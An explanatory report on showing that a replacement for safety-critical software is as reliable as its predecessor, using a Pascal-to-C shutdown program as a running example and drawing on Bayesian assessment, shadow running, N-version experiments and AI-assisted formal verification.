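Salako and colleagues' claim that serious harm is rare therefore rests on experience, and how strong it is depends on the kind of change. It is plausible for repairs of a few lines, which seldom needed further fixes in Beale's Linux data, but there is no comparable figure for complete rewrites.

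Giving no credit at all can also reduce safety. If the C program has to start from zero, the company will need another ten years to match the old record, and may keep a Pascal program that few of its engineers can maintain. Salako and colleagues propose that the assessor instead state a probability that the replacement is no worse than its predecessor, and justify it with evidence such as how often similar changes have reduced reliability.

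## How much credit can a replacement take from its predecessor's record?

An assessor who can say how likely the replacement is to be no worse can turn that probability into a limit on its pfd. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how to do this when system B takes over the job of system A, with the same requirements and the same kinds of demand. They write the no-worse-than claim as

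P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A) = c

If c is 0.9, the assessor is 90% confident that B's pfd is no higher than A's. Regulators already use informal versions of this claim, such as "substantial equivalence" for American medical devices and "globally at least equivalent" for French railways. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it.

### From c to a limit on the pfd

Suppose first that the assessor knows A's pfd exactly and calls it p_A. With probability c, B's pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c, B is worse than A, and the claim doesn't limit how much worse. The cautious assumption is then that B fails on every demand. Averaging over the two cases, B's expected pfd is at most

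c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p_A)

The expected pfd is also the probability that B will fail on its next demand. If p_A is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the limit is 0.1009. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt about the replacement, since A's pfd contributes only 0.0009.

In practice, nobody knows A's pfd exactly. An assessor might instead be 99% sure that it is no higher than 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues write the remaining doubt as α_A, which here is 0.01. B is now certain to have a pfd of at most p_A only if both beliefs are true: A is as good as the assessor thinks, and B is no worse than A. The first belief is false with probability α_A and the second with probability 1 − c. In the worst case the two are never false together, so the doubts add up, and both beliefs are true with a probability of only c − α_A. As long as c is larger than α_A, B's expected pfd is at most

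1 − (c − α_A)(1 − p_A)

For the shutdown program, with c at 0.9, this comes to 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or 0.111. Before any testing, the company would have to allow for the C program failing on one in nine shutdowns. That rate is slightly too high even for SIL 1, although the Pascal program's record is good enough for SIL 3.

### What clean tests add

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine these beliefs with tests of B. Many priors fit the three numbers p_A, α_A and c, and the assessor reports the worst result that any of them gives after the tests.

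For the C program, the worst prior gives 89% of the probability to a pfd of exactly 0.001 and the other 11% to a single higher value, which depends on the number of tests. A program that always fails would not get past the first test, so a clean test rules it out. A program with a pfd just above 0.001 would probably pass many tests, but it would add little to the average. The most damaging value is in between. For ten tests it is about 0.096, and a program that bad still has a 37% chance of passing all ten. After ten clean tests, the probability of the bad case has fallen from 11% to about 4.4%, and the expected pfd is

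0.044 × 0.096 + 0.956 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0051

The table applies the same method to other values of c, keeping p_A at 0.001 and α_A at 0.01.

| Confidence that B is no worse (c) | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.028 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.00100 |

The value of c and A's record both matter a great deal for an untested replacement and hardly at all after 1,000 clean tests. An assessor who ignored A and started from the even prior, in which every pfd is equally likely, would get 0.083 after ten clean tests and would need about 190 to reach 0.0051. But after 1,000 clean tests, the even prior gives 0.00100, slightly lower than the figure that uses A's record. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change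 Reliability*, likewise find that evidence from before a change helps most while experience after the change is still limited.

### From 99% confidence to 99% belief

For α_A to be 0.01, the formula needs a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001, which depends on the prior as well as the field record. The record's 4,600 clean demands support that bound at 99% confidence, but this is not the same as a 99% probability. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", even though people make decisions with both.

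With the even prior, the two numbers happen to agree. Updating it on 4,600 clean demands gives a 99.0% probability that the pfd is at most 0.001. A more cautious assessor can use a formula from Zhao and colleagues, which starts with a probability θ that the program met a stricter engineering goal ε. After n clean demands, the lowest justifiable confidence that the pfd is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

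If the goal for the Pascal program is one in 10,000, an assessor who was at least 61% sure beforehand that the program met it can now claim 99% confidence. One who started at 50% can claim 98.4%, and one who started at 10% only 87%. In the last case α_A is about 0.13, and the limit for an untested C program doubles to 0.23. So the company needs some evidence of how well its engineers designed the Pascal program, as well as the record.

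The record also has to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. If the software's log counts failures but doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The Pascal program has no failures to classify, but many other systems with long records do.

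### Why the limit stops at p_A

However many tests the C program passes, the limit in the table never falls below 0.001. The assessor said only that A's pfd was 0.001 or less, and that B's was no higher than A's. Under the worst prior consistent with those statements, both pfds are exactly 0.001. Because this prior rules out any lower pfd, passing more tests can't reduce the limit, even though a program with a pfd of 0.001 would have less than a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row.

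Nobody would sincerely hold that belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe such a prior as a cautious reading of the evidence that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs but doesn't represent them. The assessor can remedy this by saying more about A, if there is evidence to support it.

A may contain no faults at all, and every test without a failure makes this more likely. If A is fault-free and B is no worse, B never fails either. The next table gives the limits that Littlewood and colleagues calculate, with c at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged.

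| Probability that A is fault-free | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0047 | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| 95% | 0.0042 | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |

A 50% chance that the Pascal program is fault-free is therefore enough to bring the limit for the C program within the SIL 4 range after 10,000 clean tests. This works only if the chance that the Pascal program is fault-free is greater than the doubt about the C program, which is 10% here. Otherwise the doubt could apply to every case in which the Pascal program is fault-free, and the floor would not change.

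Justifying the 50% is the hard part. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) estimates this kind of probability from earlier products. If a development process has repeatedly produced similar systems that ran for a long time without failing, its next system may well be fault-free too. The argument is more plausible for a program that compares a pressure with a limit than for an operating system.

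An assessor who won't go that far can describe A's pfd with a complete probability distribution. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, A's pfd averages about 0.001 but has a 10% chance of being below about 0.0001. With c at 0.9, the floor falls to about 0.0001, and 10,000 failure-free tests reduce B's expected pfd to 0.00026. The floor exists because the 10% doubt about B may apply in exactly the cases where A's pfd is lowest.

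### Why A's distribution is the wrong prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues show that using a complete distribution for A as the prior for B, then updating it on B's tests, gives optimistic results even when B is certainly no worse than A (c = 1).

Before any tests, the shortcut of treating B as exactly as good as A is safe, because that is the worst case the no-worse-than claim allows. It can be unsafe once B has passed tests. Suppose A and B both have a pfd of 0.01. B will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tests, so a clean result effectively rules this case out. But the claim also allows B to be better than A, with a pfd of, say, 0.00024. B would then have about a 9% chance of passing every test, so a clean result doesn't rule this case out. Tests are less likely to expose a mediocre program like this than a bad one, and the shortcut leaves out many of the mediocre programs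 that the claim allows.

For a distribution averaging about 0.001, the shortcut gives B an expected pfd of 0.000083 after 10,000 tests without a failure. The true worst case is 0.000138, about 1.7 times as high. After 100,000 such tests, the true worst case is three times the shortcut's figure, so the shortcut's relative error grows with more testing.

### When a longer record makes the case harder

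Many assessors want a level of confidence that the pfd meets a required limit, instead of an expected pfd. They can't reuse the same worst-case prior, because the worst case depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for a different claim always gives an optimistic result.

Their example is a self-driving car that must be shown, with 95% confidence, to be at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a fatal accident are enough. Suppose version A drives those miles and the maker then updates it to version B. If B is certainly no worse than A, it needs no further miles. If c is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if c is 0.8, about 170 million.

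The last figure is more than twice what A needed, even though the assessment of B also uses A's record. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief about A's design but has stated only an 80% chance that B is no worse than A. An assessor who also has direct evidence for B's design should state it.

The table applies the formula from Zhao and colleagues to the shutdown program. It assumes that the assessor was 90% sure that the Pascal program met a pfd goal of 0.0001, and that c is 0.9. The company wants 95% confidence that the C program's pfd is no higher than 0.001.

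| Clean demands on the Pascal program | Clean tests the C program needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,730 |
| 2,200 | 1,320 |
| 4,600 | 1,480 |
| 46,000 | 6,070 |

A longer record helps at first, but the benefit peaks at around 2,200 demands. A record ten times as long as the real one would more than triple the testing the C program needs.

Salako and colleagues find the same pattern in their 2021 paper and trace it to the 10% doubt about B. The no-worse-than claim doesn't specify when B is likely to be worse than A, so the worst prior places the whole 10% on one combination, in which A is practically perfect and B just misses the required limit. Each demand that A handles without failure makes a perfect A more plausible. A Pascal program with a pfd of one in 10,000 would have had only a 1% chance of a clean record over 46,000 demands, while a perfect one was certain to have it. Under this prior, evidence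 that A is perfect therefore also makes the combination in which B is inadequate more probable.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience gives no reason to believe such a thing. They agree, but point out that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They suggest one possible explanation, that the assessor may have left out something the evidence supports.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, identify a missing statement that often fits. They distinguish two meanings of c, the probability that the new system B is no worse than the old system A. In the first, a company has moved to a better development process, and 90% of the time a system from the new process is no worse than one from the old. This figure describes the two groups of systems, so B is less likely to match A if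 A turns out to be exceptionally good. In the second, B is a modified version of A, and there is a 90% chance that the modification did no harm, however good or bad A was.

With the second meaning, which they call unconditional improvement, the paradox disappears and a longer record for A always raises confidence in B. But however long A's record grows, confidence in an untested B can't rise above c. If c is 0.9, the C program would need about 830 clean tests to reach 95% confidence, even if the Pascal program's record were endless.

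The company plans to translate the program routine by routine. This fits the second meaning fairly well, because a translator is about equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the original has a rare fault. A new team writing the program from the specification would have to rely on the first meaning, because the new program's faults would have little to do with A's.

### Trading old scenarios for new ones

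The same mathematics works when the program stays the same and its environment changes. The claim is then that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5 as a case where people believed this and were wrong.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. In their example, adverse scenarios such as rain or poor visibility make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they set c at 0.9. They assume an 80% probability, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 in summer.

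After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The overall estimate is that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one.

The paper omits the proof, and its confidence levels look too high for guaranteed minimums. The 2021 formula from Salako and colleagues covers the same three beliefs and gives 84.7% confidence for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, where the paper gives 89.9%. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios changes less. By the 2021 formula, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. The saving peaks at about 260 summer scenarios, with 2,200 winter ones, and beyond about 5,600 winter scenarios, counting the winter record would increase the number of summer scenarios needed. The assessor would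 need the unconditional form of the claim to avoid that.

This exchange rate doesn't carry over to a rewrite, because it is for a car whose surroundings changed but whose software didn't. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

### Where c could come from

Even in the seasonal example, the value of c is partly a guess. A fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but the paper does not calculate 0.9 from those percentages. Salako and colleagues describe several situations in which an assessor might justify a value for c, and the table summarises the main ones.

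| Change from A to B | Why B should be no worse | Why c is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New system built by better methods | Better methods usually leave fewer faults | B may be an unusually poor product, or A an unusually good one |
| Known defects repaired | Some of A's failures no longer occur | Repairs sometimes add faults |
| Independent safety monitor added | B fails only on demands where A would also fail | The addition may introduce a design fault |
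| Harsh test environment to normal use | Demands that tend to cause failures are rarer | Engineers may have misjudged which demands are harsh |
| Off-the-shelf product moved to gentler use | Difficult input sequences are rarer | The product may still be less reliable there, possibly by a lot |

The argument for the safety monitor is the strongest because it is purely logical. If the monitor can only add shutdowns, every dangerous failure of B is also a failure of A. For repairs, the assessor can count how often similar repairs have made a program worse. Beale's data on the Linux kernel suggest a rate of about 3.6% for fixes of three to five lines, which would put c at roughly 0.96. Without usable data, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since repairs improve a program more often than they damage it.

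Translating the Pascal program into C doesn't fit any row of the table. Nobody expects the C version to be more reliable, so the best likely result is equal reliability, and c is essentially the probability that the translators make no harmful mistake. If careful checking reduces the expected number of mistakes to 0.1, and mistakes occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the expected number is one, the chance is 37%. These values of c are slightly pessimistic, because a mistake that no demand triggers does no harm.

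The choice has large consequences. The next table keeps the assumptions of the earlier one, with 4,600 clean demands on the Pascal program.

| c | Clean tests the C program needs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,030 |
| 0.9 | 1,480 |
| 0.95 | 660 |
| 0.98 or more | 0 |

With c at 0.5, the C program needs more tests than the 3,000 that ordinary arithmetic requires for a program with no predecessor, so a weak no-worse-than claim is useless here. A very strong claim makes testing seem unnecessary. Because a few percentage points in c can decide whether the company tests the program at all, the evidence for c deserves as much scrutiny as the field record. Salako and colleagues warn against trying several forms of the claim and keeping the one with the best result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

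For a translation, evidence could come from checking the new code against the old or from shadow running, which would both reveal mistakes before they mattered. But neither method could easily show that B is no worse in the strict sense, because a single mistake that causes a failure once in a million demands would make that claim false.

A claim with a small margin would be easier to support. The company might argue that the translation adds at most 0.0005 to the pfd. That would raise the floor from 0.001 to 0.0015, which is well within SIL 2 but rules out SIL 3 unless the assessor can justify a lower p_A.

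Credit from a predecessor's record is worth more when the replacement is harder to test. If the company has a trustworthy simulator that runs one demand a minute, it can run 4,600 tests in just over three days, so credit from the Pascal program saves it very little. The maker of a self-driving car that needs tens of millions of miles of test driving has much more to gain.

If tests are expensive and c is weak, the owner can introduce the replacement gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose starting on a small scale, where the risk is acceptable, and expanding as safe operation builds confidence. The chemicals company could install the C program on 46 of its reactors and leave the Pascal program on the other 414. The new code would then face about 46 real demands a year, with the relief valves still in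 place as a backup.

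## How can a rewrite be shown to behave like the original?

Engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and see whether their outputs ever differ. When B fails on a demand, either A fails too, or A is right and the two programs disagree. B's pfd therefore can't exceed the sum of two probabilities:

pfd_B ≤ pfd_A + d

The disagreement rate, d, is the probability that A and B give different outputs on a demand from the operational profile. Engineers can measure d without knowing which program is right, because a computer only has to check whether the two outputs match.

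Suppose the chemicals company compares its Pascal and C programs on 30,000 representative demands and finds no disagreement. The arithmetic for failure-free demands also applies to agreement, so d is below 0.0001 at 95% confidence. The field record puts the Pascal program's pfd below 0.001 at 99% confidence. If both bounds hold, the C program's pfd is below their sum, 0.0011. The first bound has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second 1%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 6%. The company can therefore claim a pfd below 0.0011 with at least 94% confidence.

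That just misses the SIL 3 limit of 0.001. The company could get below the limit by dividing the 6% of doubt equally between the record and the comparison, as long as it decides this before running the comparison. At 97% confidence each, the record puts the Pascal program's pfd below 0.00076 and the comparison puts d below 0.00012, so the C program's pfd is below 0.00088.

These figures hold only if the 30,000 demands are drawn independently from the demand profile the C program will face. The comparison must also cover everything that matters about an output, including when the valve closes. The test must run the compiled program that will go into service, on the same model of controller, and the count must restart after any repair. The reactors produce only 460 demands a year, so shadow running alone would take 65 years. A simulator that runs one demand a minute would take three weeks,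 provided its demands are representative.

If engineers knew the correct response to each of the 30,000 demands, the same clean result would put the C program's pfd below 0.0001 at 95% confidence, without relying on the Pascal program's record. Direct testing is better for a program that compares a pressure with a limit, because the correct response is easy to work out. Comparison is more useful when correct outputs are hard to work out, because the original program supplies an answer for every input.

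Engineers can also test the C program by replaying the sensor readings from the company's log, since they have already checked the Pascal program's response to each of the 4,600 real demands. If the C program also responds correctly every time, it has passed 4,600 tests from real use, which support the same bound as the Pascal program's own record. The programmers must not have used the same log to debug the C program, or its success would partly reflect their corrections. The log records what happened after the Pascal program acted, so if the C program closed the valve half a second later, engineers couldn't tell from the log how high the pressure would have risen in that time.

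### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, checks its customers' requests against rules that the customers write. A rule might let a user read the photos in her own folder. The program that makes these decisions supports more than 200 services and runs over a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon replaced it.

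After about a decade, the engineers found it increasingly hard to be confident that a complex change would not disrupt customers. They decided to write a new engine and prove it correct. The project took four years, and the effort was split evenly between the specification, proofs and code, the compiler, and testing.

The engineers first had to reconstruct a specification from the old engine's Java code and documentation. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about programs. They then proved 52 statements they expected to be true. One was that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule allowing it.

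A specification can satisfy all these statements and still differ from the old engine, so the engineers also made it executable and compared the two on generated inputs. They wrote generators that produced rules and requests likely to match, because the engine would have denied purely random requests immediately, without running most of its code. These tests exposed 13 differences, and the engineers corrected the specification each time.

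Next, they wrote a fast version of the engine in Dafny and proved that each of its methods returns the same value as the specification on every input. A new compiler turned this version into Java. They tested the compiler on randomly generated programs, which revealed several bugs, but they did not prove it correct. They also designed the compiler to produce readable Java, so the people who ran the old engine could review the result.

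Shadow running lasted throughout 2023, starting with 0.1% of samples and increasing to all of them. It revealed seven more mismatches, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. In one case, the engineers had left milliseconds out of dates and times, reasoning that they would not matter because a new rule can take seconds to spread through Amazon's network. The old engine did use milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes reached different decisions. Other mismatches concerned wildcards, which stand for any characters in a name, and unusual text encodings.

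The engineers settled these disagreements by making the new engine behave like the old one. This was sensible because customers had written their rules around the old engine's behaviour, but it would also have preserved any mistakes they had come to depend on.

The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 production samples. Amazon put it into service in early 2024 and kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month. After finding no differences, Amazon switched the old engine off. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, writes in AWS's *An unexpected discovery* that "no one noticed" the change.

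If the 10^15 samples were independent, they would put d below 3 × 10^-15 at 95% confidence. At a billion requests a second, that bound still allows about one disagreement every four days. But the samples are far from independent, because the same programs keep sending the same requests under the same rules. They amount to about 12 days of the engine's full traffic, so a rule that matters only at the end of the financial year might not have come up.

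Chakarov and colleagues proved that the new code follows the specification, but they relied on testing to show that the specification matched the old engine. An engine that ignored milliseconds could have passed every proof if the specification ignored them too. The two methods complement each other well. A mistake in a short specification often affects a whole class of inputs, such as all times that include fractions of a second, so a large comparison will probably find it. A comparison could easily miss a coding slip, which may affect only one odd combination of inputs, but a proof would rule it out.

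The proofs also depend on 1,557 lines that describe how Java's standard libraries behave, which the Dafny tool does not check. Unrelated changes to the code or tools often broke the proofs, delaying releases by up to 14 days until the engineers rewrote the most fragile ones. However, the proofs allowed the engineers to speed up the code during shadow running and confirm each time that it still met the specification. They never saw one of these optimisations cause a wrong decision.

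### What agreement can hide

Ordinary traffic contains few unusual inputs. If one demand in a million involves a particular kind of sensor fault, 30,000 representative demands have only a 3% chance of including it. Such demands are too rare to invalidate the bound on the average pfd, but they may be the most dangerous ones. Engineers have to create these cases deliberately, along with inputs that should never occur. For example, Cloudflare's old and new proxies handled an oversized file very differently, which months of normal traffic had not revealed.

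A comparison of outputs can also miss differences in timing. Two shutdown programs may both order the valve to close, but one fails if its order comes too late. In shadow running, only the predecessor acts, so if the C program would have closed the valve later than the Pascal program did, it is never tested at the higher pressure that would have followed.

Overload is hard to reproduce if the shadow program runs on spare hardware with plenty of memory. Amazon ran its new engine in production and found performance differences that laboratory tests had not revealed. Services used different kinds of rules, and processor load or the automatic clearing of unused memory could suddenly change the engine's speed.

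Comparing outputs also can't detect a fault that B has copied from A. If the Pascal program fails on one demand in 5,000 and the C program fails on the same demands in the same way, their outputs will always match. The inequality allows for this by including A's pfd, so the limit can't fall below A's pfd however often the outputs agree. A separate team might avoid copying faults by writing B from the specification without looking at A's code.

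### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 versions, all written in Pascal, had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

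They then ran a million more random tests on every version and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested several million times. They estimated that a million unusual radar events correspond to about 20 years of real use.

Most of the versions were very reliable, but they varied widely. In a million tests each, six never failed and the worst failed 9,656 times. A program that runs a million tests without failing has a pfd below 0.000003 at 95% confidence, so the worst version's pfd was probably more than 3,000 times as high as that of the best ones. The acceptance tests could not reliably tell them apart, because a program as bad as the worst version has about a 14% chance of passing 200 tests. A long record for one version would therefore have been a poor guide to another's reliability, even though both came from the same specification and had passed the same kind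 of test.

The versions also tended to fail on the same inputs. The last column of the table shows how many failures the versions would share if each failed independently at its own rate.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder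 than others, and they do not blame the specification for the shared faults.

At the time, some researchers proposed testing safety software by writing two versions and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. The results are a reason to distrust that method. One version failed 936 tests, and a version from the other university also failed 325 of these. If both gave the same wrong answers on those 325, comparing them would have missed 35% of the first version's failures.

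Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the programs in their experiment were no longer than about 1,000 lines, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that other applications might give different results. But the programs were closer in size to a shutdown program than to an operating system, so the results are more relevant to the chemicals company than to the maker of a large system.

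Interest in separate versions has revived because language models can write them cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many programs from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share even more mistakes than versions by different students. If so, agreement among ten generated C programs is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among ten independent ones.

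Two versions can still be useful together if the system goes to a safe state whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which the signals turn red if two programs give different results. The chemicals company could run both the Pascal and C programs on every reactor and let either one close the valve. As with an independent safety monitor, the pair's pfd could not be higher than the Pascal program's unless connecting them introduced a new fault. The company would have more unnecessary shutdowns and would still have to maintain the Pascal program, but the arrangement could work for a year or two while the C program builds its own record.

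### Translation by language models

Much recent research on automatic translation concerns moving C programs into Rust. In a typical system, a language model suggests Rust code and revises it until the Rust compiler accepts it. The system then runs both programs on random inputs for a limited time and compares their outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses this method and calls it "(weak) equivalence checking".

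Testing misses any difference that none of the test inputs trigger. *Heimdall* (2026) finds that almost all such translation systems rely on fuzzing or generated tests. Heimdall itself translates eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and accepts a translation only after a formal check shows that it is equivalent to the original.

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that also uses proofs. AI agents try to prove that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that it can do only what the C program could do. The tool compares the programs after compilers have turned both into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. A separate program, Rocq, checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it.

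Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on language-model translations of 519 C programs. It proved 486 correct, found three wrong, and left 30 undecided. Checking each translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Two earlier tools had not found the inputs that exposed the three wrong translations. One of those tools examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can't rule out a difference that appears later.

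For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, refinement is close to what an owner would mean by equivalence. One exception is an operation whose result the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If the C program does this, Kim and colleagues' definition allows the Rust program to do anything. A compiled C program may have handled inputs that trigger such a read harmlessly for years, only because of what happened to be in memory. Its field record would include those successes, but the proof would not guarantee that the translation repeats them.

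Knight and Leveson found a fault of this kind in one of their Pascal programs. On one path through a function, the student forgot to set the result, so the function returned whatever was already in memory. The program passed its 200 acceptance tests, and the fault caused only 607 failures in a million tests. Its effect depended on the Pascal system, because some systems clear memory first. If the company's Pascal program contains such a fault, an exact translation into C could start to fail because the C compiler treats memory differently.

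R2C2's definition also doesn't cover how long a program takes to run. The proof stops at LLVM IR, so a mistake in translating that to machine code could still make the programs behave differently. Kim and colleagues limit the method to programs with one public function, although they suggest checking larger programs one function at a time. A shutdown program might fit within these limits, but its timing would need a separate check.

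### Proofs that software won't crash

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company, on a much larger set of proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

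The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that feed inputs to these libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, they guarantee that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

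OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, in libraries that had already gone through a large fuzzing programme. Rare inputs could still make those libraries fail, and differential fuzzing of a translation could miss such inputs too.

Proofs that the old and new versions of a program never crash do not show that the two are equivalent. The versions could still disagree on every input, because a program can return wrong answers without crashing. Ubuntu's faulty `date` command, for example, ran normally while it printed the wrong time.

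The same method could prove equivalence if an engineer wrote a test that runs A and B on the same input and asserts that their outputs match. A proof that this assertion never fails would show that the programs agree on every input up to the size limit. The proof would cover the compiled code, including any mistakes the compiler made.

Another way to connect an old program and a new one is to prove that both follow the same published specification. The two must then agree on everything the specification determines, though they can still differ wherever it leaves a choice. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the format's official specification.

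Engineers can also prove properties of software exactly as users receive it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the unmodified machine code of Signal's messaging library has several security properties. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program can check. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the security properties and the processor, and people have to judge whether those lines are right. Like Anthropic's results, this one covers a single program and doesn't compare it with a predecessor.

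Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Amazon's experience supports this, since every mismatch in shadow running came from the specification. R2C2 avoids much of the problem by using the original program as the specification. Nobody has to write down what the C program does, but the translation has to reproduce the original's mistakes.

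### A proof for the shutdown program

The chemicals company's program is probably small enough for a proof that the compiled Pascal and C versions give the same outputs. The proof would reduce d to zero for every input it covers, including inputs that no reactor has produced in ten years. It would not lower the limit that the Pascal program's own pfd sets. For example, if the Pascal program had the wrong pressure limit, the C program would have it too.

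The remaining doubt would be about the proof's assumptions. The model of the controller might be inaccurate, the proof might leave out timing, or one of the programs might depend on something the engineers did not model. An assessor could express this doubt through c, the confidence that the replacement is no worse than its predecessor. In the earlier calculation, the C program needed no tests if c was at least 98%, so a convincing proof could in principle replace testing.

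Skipping the tests would still be unwise. Replaying the 4,600 logged demands on a real controller would take only a few days, and it would check the C program's timing and the hardware's behaviour, which the proof is most likely to have left out.

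## What must be certified again when software is changed or published?

The chemicals company could not simply install the C program, even with a convincing proof of equivalence. Many of the reviews, analyses and test results in the Pascal program's safety case concern code that would no longer be running. Engineers identify these through change impact analysis, which traces a change to every requirement, test and safety argument it affects. They then redo the work that no longer holds.

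IEC 61508 requires a set procedure for any modification to software in service. According to The 61508 Association, work may start only after an authorised person approves a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then analyse the effect on safety and decide which phase of development they must return to. The company would probably return to the coding phase, because the translation doesn't change the specification, and would then have to repeat every later phase.

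The company would have to verify the changed modules and any others the change affects, revalidate the complete system, and run regression tests to check that the change hasn't broken functions that worked before. Its plan would have to name the people doing the work, show that they are competent, and cover all 460 reactors. The guide makes no exception for software with a good field record.

### Tracing a change through the evidence

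Developers traditionally do this tracing by hand. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of its inputs and their version numbers. A computer can then flag any evidence whose inputs have since changed.

Their example is software that monitors the fuel in a heavy road vehicle, where an empty tank would cut power to the steering and brakes. Engineers had used an automatic checker to show that the program's five threads, which take turns on one processor, could not block each other or run forever without making progress. If someone merges two of the threads, the design gets a new version number and the computer flags the old analysis.

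The same check could follow indirect links. For example, a life test of a component may supply a failure rate to one analysis, whose result is used in a second. If the component changes, the test and both analyses are suspect. The table applies the idea to some typical evidence for the shutdown program.

| Evidence | Inputs | After the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pressure limit | Reactor design, chemistry | Still valid |
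| Relief valve calculations | Reactor design, valve | Still valid |
| Code review | Pascal source | Redo |
| Test results | Test cases, compiled Pascal program, controller | Keep the test cases and run them again |
| Response time measurements | Compiled Pascal program, controller | Redo |
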